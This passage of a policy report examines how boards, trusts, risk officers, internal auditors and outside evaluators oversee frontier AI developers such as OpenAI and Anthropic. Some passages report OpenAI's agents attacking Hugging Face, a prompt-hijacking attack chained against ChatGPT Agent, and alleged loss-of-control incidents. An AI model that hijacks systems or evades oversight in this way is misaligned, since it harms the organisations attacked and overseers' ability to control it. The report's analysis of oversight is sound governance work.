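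Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. This overlap keeps the Foundation better informed, because its directors hear about the company's plans directly. However, most of them are judging themselves when they decide whether to remove the company's directors. A director who voted for a rushed launch is unlikely to vote to punish the board that approved it.

Fried makes the opposite criticism, arguing that the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the 2023 directors were. However, he says that Altman selected the current directors, and he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. Both criticisms can be right, because the directors are legally free to ignore investors, but their seats on the company's board give them reasons to think like investors.

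At a developer under nonprofit control, a majority of the safety committee should serve only on the nonprofit's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and Paul Christiano do so, but committee members who sit on both boards could outvote them. The nonprofit should also be unable to remove a committee member merely for refusing a release. OpenAI's nonprofit would at least have to notify California's attorney general if it abolished the committee's power to halt releases.

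### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust exists to serve a purpose, whereas most trusts manage money for particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). At first it could choose one of five directors, and its share was to grow as time passed or the company raised money. It now has the right to appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

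Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but two other shares give their holders more power over the board. According to Anthropic's preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's Class T share elects and removes the majority of the board but carries no vote on general shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither the Class T nor the Class F share has any economic rights.

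Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, normally needs the support of three others. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share follows the split among Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders' own Class A shares gave each of them another 1.6 per cent of the total vote after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote the same way, they have about 61 per cent. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent and still control general votes.

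The trust is supposed to balance the founders, but it has not always filled its seats. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted on an online forum that trust-appointed directors first became a majority in April 2026. One of them resigned the next month, and by early October the trust had not replaced him, which left it without the majority it was legally entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have decided the matter if the three trust directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it.

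If the trust fills all four seats, its directors can probably outvote the others on a release. They could also dismiss Amodei, because the board chooses the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss him directly. The trust would have to persuade its directors or replace them. According to Gioino, some board decisions need more than a simple majority, which could let the other directors block those decisions.

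The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such important decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in helping choose Anthropic's first trustees could either help preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Lichtenberg lists four trustees and one empty seat as of the October filing. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to head the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That concern is fair, but trustees don't need to test models themselves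 if they appoint directors who can question the people who do.

### How Anthropic's arrangement can change

The founders' share lapses if too many of them leave. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus lets the company take back the share without paying for it 450 days after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so if those three directors were in different groups, shareholders could not replace them all at one annual meeting.

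The trust's share has no expiry date, but others may be able to overrule the trust. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors, according to Fried. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter that loops examined did not contain the investors' override. It allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed, so loops presumed that the override was in the unpublished trust agreement.

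Mowshowitz reads the new prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters. If his reading is correct, insiders no longer need outside investors' agreement to overrule the trust. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a dangerous model, the founders could campaign among the staff to reverse the decision. Employees could threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did in support of Altman, but they would also have a formal vote. Employees who shared the trust's concerns could refuse to join the founders, so this override might protect a cautious board better than an override controlled by investors.

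Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. The older policy that Stelling and colleagues scored did not name one. KSL says its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it appointed Liddell too. That should protect both from the founders' ordinary votes, although Narasimhan also has a very large company to run. A third member with experience in AI safety would prevent tied votes and add expertise that neither is known for.

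The safety committee should be able to report directly to the trustees. Otherwise, they might not learn that the board had ignored the committee until they next chose directors. The trust already receives advance notice of certain major actions, which according to loops include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic could extend this notice to any decision to overrule the safety committee or change its members.

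The trust's control over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so the company does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. If a nominating committee also proposes members for the safety committee, as many do, executives should have no part in those proposals.

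Longer terms would also make the trustees more secure. A trustee with a one-year term could lose the seat soon after an unpopular vote, though fellow trustees, not the company, would make that decision. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend that members of such bodies serve fixed, staggered terms, be removable only for good cause, and have irrevocable funding.

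### Companies that a founder controls

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry extra votes. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also concentrated power in Elon Musk when it listed its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Both men are also chief executives. Their boards could legally dismiss them, but a founder with most of the votes can then elect directors to reinstate him. A safety committee at such a company may report its concerns and delay a launch for a while, but it can't win a long dispute with the founder.

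Founder control protects a company from impatient investors, and a cautious founder could use it to hold back a dangerous model. But it also lets a founder resist people who want more caution. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Their proposals might not have prevented the harm, but the activists had little chance of getting a founder with extra votes to act on them.

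A safety committee at a founder-controlled company therefore needs protection that the founder cannot easily withdraw. The founder could agree to create a special share whose holder elects the committee's members, as Anthropic did for its trust, or sign a contract with an outside body that can enforce the committee's decisions. The company could also promise to tell its external auditor within a day if anyone removed a member or overruled the committee's refusal to approve a launch. The committee could still be overruled, but people outside the company would learn of the danger before the launch.

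Meta has shown that a founder can accept outside decisions on some matters. Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on its Oversight Board, count more than 200 binding decisions by the board on whether posts should stay up. The board has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of them at least in part. But restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying its best model could cost a great deal, so this record is only weak evidence that Zuckerberg would accept a binding safety committee.

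### A laboratory inside a conglomerate

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Executives at Google and Alphabet can replace the laboratory's leaders, and Alphabet's board has final authority. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with extra votes, so Alphabet has some of the problems of founder control.

A safety council of the laboratory's own staff may understand the models very well, but if it refused to approve one, Alphabet, the parent company, could overrule it or give the decision to another part of the company. A safety-minded majority on Alphabet's board could replace executives and stop every Google product from using a model. But those directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing, and may spend only a few hours a year on the laboratory's safety tests.

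A wealthy parent company can relieve some of the commercial pressure on a laboratory, since the laboratory can still pay its staff if a model is delayed. But the parent may also want the model in many products at once. A promise to behave well is not enough to settle such conflicts. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that the motto had no legal force.

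Alphabet should make the safety committee part of its own board and give it authority over the model wherever the group uses it. A committee limited to releases by Google DeepMind would miss a launch by the search or cloud business. DeepMind's safety staff should be able to contact the committee directly, because their objections might otherwise pass through several managers who want the product released. An expert with no role at Alphabet would have to attend as an adviser, since only directors can sit on a board committee.

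### Whether investors should be able to remove the board

Investors have reason to dislike directors they cannot remove, because if the directors make a costly mistake, the owners bear the loss and the directors lose little. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that its structure makes an unwanted takeover harder. Shareholders also tend to dislike the public benefit form because it gives the board more power.

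Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter add that protected directors can damage their own cause. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold Unilever investments, and Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value within months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its entire ice cream business.

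Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman returned and the directors most concerned about safety left. He prefers Anthropic's trust, as it stood before the listing, because he thinks directors whom investors can remove will avoid going too far. His argument rests on three companies, one of which hasn't yet faced a serious conflict. No one knows how OpenAI would have behaved after 2023 if investors had controlled its board from the start, and it might have been even less careful.

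Investors can do well under founder control. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may exist because the most promising companies find it easiest to demand unusual terms. Investor returns also do not measure harm to other people.

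The safety case for protecting directors from removal is that they may need to put the public ahead of investors' profits. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Musk offered so much more for Twitter than the directors' advisers thought it was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to control it. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. An AI company's directors could face a similar choice if a customer offered billions for early access to a dangerous model. The right to consider the public would not help much if investors could remove them for refusing.

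The risk to investors depends partly on how much the protected directors control. Directors who can overrule investors on pay, mergers and strategy may do a lot of damage without making anyone safer. A committee that can only delay or restrict a dangerous model can do less damage, and it protects people who have no vote in the company. At a high-risk developer, shareholders could keep the right to replace a failing board, provided that new directors could not reverse a refusal to release a model on safety grounds for several months. The delay would give outside evaluators time to retest the model, and investors would gain much less from replacing the board just to release the model before a rival's.

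## Risk officers, release decisions and internal audit

Even directors who cannot easily be removed depend on employees to tell them how dangerous a model is. Several managers may summarise the testing staff's results before a director reads them, and each summary may leave out a doubt about a test or a colleague's objection.

### OpenAI's route to a release

OpenAI's staff first run quick automated tests to check whether a new model might have reached a higher tier of risk. If it scores high, they examine slower evidence before deciding, such as attacks on the model by human experts and evaluations by outside firms, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. OpenAI treats a test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out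 that the model was.

The evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs but cannot impose them. Management then decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under the 2025 memorandum, the board's Safety and Security Committee can still halt a release.

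If management accepts the remaining risk, OpenAI records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. That record may be the most useful document in the process. Suppose Birch, the invented company whose model can break into well-defended networks, accepted the risk of a release because only vetted customers would have access. If Birch later opened the model to everyone, a director or auditor could see from the record that the decision needed to be reviewed.

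The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still seems to be in force. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it used the existing thresholds to classify its Astra model as Critical for cyber-security. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, listed no new version between early October and 9 November.

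In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass at each stage from research to internal use to public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so someone has to choose which cases the group sees. If that person is also responsible for the launch date, the hard cases may never reach the group, and the board committee will have nothing unusual to ask about. A written list of cases that must go to the group would remove most of this discretion.

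The group's independence is also uncertain. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* explains that, under the 2023 version of the framework, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms. If he still does, he chooses the people who advise him on whether to release a model. Such a group is useful because senior staff from several departments will know a great deal about the model. But the directors should treat its recommendation as advice from management, and should see any dissenting opinions along with it.

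The process may soon start earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, each document would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. Requiring documents at this stage would give directors a chance to intervene well before any release decision.

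### Anthropic and the executive risk officer

Anthropic has given one named executive more of the responsibility. Under the policy it replaced in February 2026, a "responsible scaling officer" shared the final decision on a release with the chief executive. The approval requirements may be different now.

This kind of arrangement protects the public only if both people must agree, so that the officer can stop a release the chief executive wants. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, or replace the officer with someone more compliant, the second approval adds little. The officer's other duties also matter, because someone who leads both research and safety has to judge work that he or she helped to plan.

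An executive risk officer is a senior manager whose main job is to assemble the company's assessment of its risks and challenge the people who create them. The role is rare among frontier developers. Of the six that later signed the White House accord, only Anthropic scored anything for it in SaferAI's ratings. OpenAI spreads the work among several people. Its May 2026 framework lets the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer, among others, propose changes to it.

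Splitting risk oversight among specialists lets them judge the risks they understand. But the cyber and biology teams may both find a model acceptable while nobody asks whether the company is testing too many dangerous models at once. A single risk officer is responsible for answering that question and gives the directors one person to contact about risk.

Birch would need a full-time risk officer with a staff, because it changes its model and its safeguards all year. At Rowan, the invented start-up with sixty employees that plans to publish its weights, a senior employee other than the head of research could do the job part-time. Cedar, whose weak model answers accounting questions, could give the job to its security chief. Whatever the company's size, the officer's bonus should not depend on a launch, and the chief executive should need the committee's consent to dismiss the officer.

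### What internal auditors would check

Even a good risk officer reports on a system that they help run. Schuett proposed internal audit as a remedy, but warned that it might slow releases, require expertise that few auditors have, and be hard to keep independent in companies dominated by their founders. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues took up the proposal and worked out the choices a company would face in setting up an internal audit function.

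Auditors begin with a list of the company's worst risks, then trace how each could happen and which controls guard against it. For a cyber-attack by a customer, the controls include the test that should reveal the model's hacking ability, the filter that should block requests for attacks, the monitoring that should catch what the filter misses, and the team that responds. Each control could be audited, and the chief audit executive picks the most important ones for the coming year's plan.

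Gomez and colleagues sort these audits into three levels and compare what each demands of the company:

| Level of audit | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests reflect what the model can do and whether its filters hold up under attack | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access to weights, logging, monitoring and incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
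| Governance | Who decides, what directors hear and whether anyone can override a safety decision | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | The whole path from a dangerous ability to the decision about it | Slowly | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and the one for governance looks too optimistic for this industry. It assumes that companies seldom change who makes decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their governance so much between October 2025 and November 2026 that an audit of either from early 2025 would have been a poor guide by November 2026. But these audits are cheap, so a company can repeat one after each major reorganisation.

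Auditing only one level can make a company look safer than it is. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident policies, but it left known software flaws unpatched and attackers used them to steal data. An audit limited to governance might have found little wrong. Auditors who look only at the surrounding systems can tell whether a company would notice an attack on its filters, but not how often such attacks succeed. If Birch can afford only part of the programme in its first year, it should follow one serious risk through all three levels, because a filter can fail in the gaps between teams without the directors hearing of it.

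In each finding, auditors identify a problem, a remedy, a responsible manager and a date. In one of the paper's invented examples, the company's routine deletion of old logs destroyed the evidence of an incident before anyone could investigate. The auditors recommend keeping the logs of suspicious sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. A company that doesn't do this might be unable to find out what its own agents had done.

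### Who does the work, how often and with what access

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own auditors know how the teams behave in practice, and sensitive material stays on the company's systems. But outsiders may doubt a company that audits itself, and the employees who understand the models best have often worked on the safeguards they would be checking. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner. But it knows less about the company, needs access to secrets that could be dangerous if leaked, and may soften its findings if it hopes to sell the company other services.

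Gomez and colleagues prefer to combine internal and outside auditors. An internal chief audit executive is responsible for the audit plan and brings in outside specialists for the hardest jobs, so only employees need to see the most sensitive material. However, each group can assume the other is following up a problem, so every finding needs one owner.

High-risk areas in most industries are audited once a year. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate the paper cites from the research group Epoch AI, so a developer would release about three models between annual audits. More frequent audits help only up to a point. The paper's sample plan allots 100 working days to an audit of a company's cyber tests. Two auditors who started on the day of a release would need ten weeks, and would finish less than six weeks before the next one. They would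 also take up the time of the safety researchers who ought to be testing the next model, resulting in what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue".

Auditing the method of testing probably makes more sense than auditing each model. If auditors establish that the safety team gives its testers enough time, uses the strongest available prompts and records every result, that finding should hold for several releases. Gomez and colleagues would audit governance and stable systems annually, and repeat audits more often where an incident or an unexpected jump in capability has shown a weakness. When something unexpected happens, auditors can carry out a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Updating the audit plan mostly takes the chief audit executive's time, so the paper treats an annual plan with periodic updates, such as quarterly ones, as the minimum. Automated checks that run all year can fill some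 of the gaps.

Access limits what auditors can conclude. Policies and organisation charts are fairly safe to share, but they show only what a company intends. Written procedures show how a safeguard is supposed to work. Auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether staff follow those procedures, and they need logs, detailed results and sometimes the model itself to check a model's tests. An auditor without that evidence should say so and offer only "limited assurance", a weaker opinion that directors should not mistake for a clean one.

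Developers have a valid security reason to hesitate before giving auditors access, because a thief could use stolen weights and an attacker could use a detailed description of the safeguards. But they can limit the risk by having auditors work in a closed environment that records their activity and prevents copying. OpenAI has already given Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, access to the hidden reasoning of two models, with limits on how long it had access and how much it could view. If a company can do this for an outside firm, it can hardly claim that giving its own auditors access is too risky.

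### A company of 60 and a company of 5,000

Rowan and Birch have equally dangerous models, and both need independent auditors, but they don't need identical audit departments. Suppose Birch has 5,000 employees and plans four audits of its model tests and filters at 100 days each, six of the surrounding systems at 80 days each and two of its governance at 40 days each. A reserve of 240 days for surprises brings the total to 1,200 days. If each auditor has 200 days a year for such work, that is a year's work for six people. Birch hires outside specialists for the 400 days of audits of model tests and filters, and a chief audit executive and four auditors for the rest.

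Almost everything worth auditing at Rowan happens before it publishes its model weights. Its audit plan allots 40 days to whether the tests were sound and included a serious attempt to remove the safeguards, 40 to who can copy the unreleased weights and how well the test systems are isolated, and 20 to what the directors were told. The total of 100 days is half a full-time job. A permanent auditor would have too little to do and, in an office of sixty people, would soon be reviewing the work of friends. Rowan's board would do better to hire an outside firm for the fieldwork and an experienced auditor to serve as chief audit executive one day a week.

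| | Rowan (60 employees) | Birch (5,000 employees) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief audit executive | Part-time, about 45 days a year | Full-time |
| Other auditors | Outside firm, 100 days | Four employees, 800 days; outside specialists, 400 days |
| Main threat to independence | The chief executive chooses the firm or offers it other work | Auditors come from the safety team or hope to join it |
| Protection | The board committee signs and renews the contract, and the firm sells Rowan nothing else | Nobody audits a former team for at least a year, and the committee sets the auditors' pay |
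| Yearly cost | About $435,000 | About $3.2 million |
| Share of revenue | 1.1% | 0.016% |

The costs assume $3,000 a day for outsiders and $400,000 a year for each employee. Rowan's costs are a far larger share of its revenue, but they don't include a department it cannot use.

The two companies differ in who employs the auditors, but the auditors' independence depends more on who can stop them. At both companies, the board committee has the usual control over the chief audit executive, the audit plan and the budget, and it receives each report at the same time as the managers, before anyone can edit it. Using an outside firm would give Rowan's auditors little independence if the chief executive could end an unwelcome audit by not renewing the firm's contract.

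Unlike Birch, Rowan has no audit staff on site for most of the year, so any of its sixty employees should be able to contact the chief audit executive directly. Rowan can also change the arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a mixed team and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. A laboratory inside a conglomerate could use its parent company's auditors, provided they do not report to the executive who runs the laboratory.

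### Two disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI's May 2026 framework mentions legal and compliance reviews but no internal audit function. Two disputes later that year suggest how such a function could have been useful.

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. Under the 2023 framework, it reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group (AGORA, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). In December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for someone to lead the technical work (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. Citing that report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) concluded that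 no single team now had the whole picture.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, adding that the leaders for cyber-security, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides seem to agree that different people own different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still have a team around them. If OpenAI's account is right, at least one executive sees all of these risks, but the board relies heavily on what she tells it.

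The other dispute is about OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team around the beginning of October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager.

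OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the attack. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They wrote that dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting and had not removed that access when she asked.

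Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety researchers, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. The three former employees had an obvious interest in defending their own account. They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to stop working with METR, but METR was among the four organisations that signed assessment agreements with the company in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

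Still, both disputes depend on facts that someone inside the company could check. Company records would show who now writes the combined assessment of a model's risks, whether Wang asked for her access to end, and what Korbak's instructions were for dealing with METR. The managers who made the decisions should not check these records themselves, and OpenAI has not said that anyone else did. An internal auditor who answered to the board committee could have examined the records within weeks and reported to the directors without publishing anything confidential.

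California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested the allegation. If there were anywhere near 80 incidents, directors should want to know how many reached the safety committee and how long each took to get there.

Contact between staff and outsiders is also still limited. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under Apollo Research's agreement, assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people. An employee who doubts a manager's account may still hesitate to say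 so in a conversation that the company will know about.

The safety committee at a high-risk developer could close part of this gap by treating certain dismissals like safety incidents. Managers who want to dismiss someone investigating an incident or dealing with an outside evaluator could suspend that person's access at once to protect the company's secrets. The chief audit executive would then have perhaps ten days to review the evidence and report to the committee before the dismissal became final. Employees who had broken the rules would still lose their jobs, but managers under investigation could not remove the investigators on their own authority.

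## External auditors, evaluators and standing review bodies

An internal auditor can tell the directors that a safeguard has failed, but people outside the company may never hear of it. Customers, governments and anyone a model might harm have to rely on outside reviewers. Some reviewers test models, some check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and a few can overrule the company. A developer that has arranged one of these kinds of review can easily give the impression that it has all three.

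### What outside reviewers do

| | External evaluator | External auditor | Standing review body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | Early access to a model, sometimes with the safeguards off | Internal documents, logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff | The file on a disputed decision, with the company's reasons |
| What it does | Tries to bring out dangerous abilities and get round safeguards | Compares what the company did with what it promised | Upholds or reverses the decision |
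| Who sees the results | The safety team, and the public if the contract allows it | The board in full, and usually the public in a shortened version | The company, which must comply, and the public |
| How it tends to fail | It has a few weeks and misses an ability that takes longer to bring out | It sees only what the company shows it, and depends on the company for its fee | It hears the case too late, or has no power over the decisions that matter most |

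Evaluators who stop testing too early can mistake serious flaws for harmless ones. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other defences would stop attackers from exploiting them. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. This attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer systems that the agent was using.

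Even a thorough test covers only the system that the evaluator examines. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one part of a company as a guide to the whole. Birch, the invented company whose model can break into well-defended networks, might put excellent filters on its public model while its engineers use an unfiltered version with much wider permissions. It could also give the public model a new tool the week after the test, or protect its public service well but leave the stored weights exposed. In each case, the evaluator's findings would be correct but would mislead readers about Birch as a whole.

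Auditing a company against its own framework takes different evidence. The closest examples so far are probably the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an outside research group. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, publicly disagreed with the company, concluding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

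METR was judging an argument there, which is easier than checking the company's conduct. If a framework allows only ten people to copy the weights, an auditor needs to see the access list. A company can also follow a bad framework perfectly. If Birch had set its cyber threshold too high, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the company kept all its promises while customers used its model to hack hospitals. A high-risk developer therefore needs model tests, which can show that a threshold is bad, as well as audits, which can show that managers ignored a good one.

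Few organisations can do either job, so developers often rely on the same ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A single reviewer can compare the four companies fairly, but if METR overlooks a danger at one, it may overlook it at all four.

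### Matching the depth of review to the risk

To show how much confidence readers can place in a review, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026.

| Level | Length | What reviewers can see | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; models the company has not mentioned | $300,000 to $600,000 |
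| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Logs, decision records, full safety documents and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; deliberate fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, system and decision, and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

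Brundage and colleagues thought that reviewers could already provide AAL-1 and might be able to provide AAL-2 by mid-2026. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. AAL-4 draws on arms control and could one day help the United States and China verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company might count as "most advanced" if, in the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the best available at the time.

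AAL-1 is enough for Cedar, a hypothetical software company whose model is so weak that the company may not count as a frontier developer. An evaluator would spend about three weeks trying to bring out dangerous abilities in the model, read a short account of Cedar's safeguards and find out who runs them. The evaluator would rely on Cedar's own statements for most other things, which is acceptable because a mistake would probably do little damage.

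Birch should have at least an AAL-2 review. Over several months, reviewers would rerun some of its cyber tests, read the record of its last release decision, and ask safety and sales staff separately how Birch made that decision. They would also confirm that the model they tested was the one customers use. The reviewers could then establish whether Birch followed any rule it has for stopping a dangerous release, while an AAL-1 review might show only that the rule exists.

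The break-even formula for stricter oversight, which divides the extra cost by the harm averted, also works for these levels. Suppose AAL-1 costs $500,000 and AAL-2 costs $1 million, and the deeper review averts another $10 million of expected harm at a high-risk developer. AAL-2 is then worth the extra $500,000 if the chance that the developer is high-risk exceeds 5 per cent. In the earlier example, that chance was 47 per cent for Birch, which a capability test had flagged, and 2.4 per cent for Cedar, which the test had cleared, so only Birch should pay for AAL-2. If AAL-3 cost a further $3 million a year and averted a further $20 million, the break-even chance would be 15 per cent, and Birch should move to AAL-3 as soon as someone can provide it. The harm figures are invented, but the costs are within the paper's estimates.

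Judging companies by how close they are to the frontier could understate the risk from Rowan, the start-up that plans to publish its weights. Its model matches Birch's at hacking but may be well behind in most other areas, so the three-month test could leave Rowan at AAL-1. It would be safer to set the level by a model's most dangerous ability. Rowan's auditors need the time and model access that AAL-2 provides before the weights are published, but they have much less of an organisation to examine because Rowan has only sixty employees.

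### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes a team of three, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* identifies as Redwood Research. The team initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

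The title of METR's 26 August report, as listed in its *Featured Research*, describes a "brief independent investigation" of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The report was therefore mainly about the agents, and an audit of how managers had handled earlier warnings would have needed other records and interviews.

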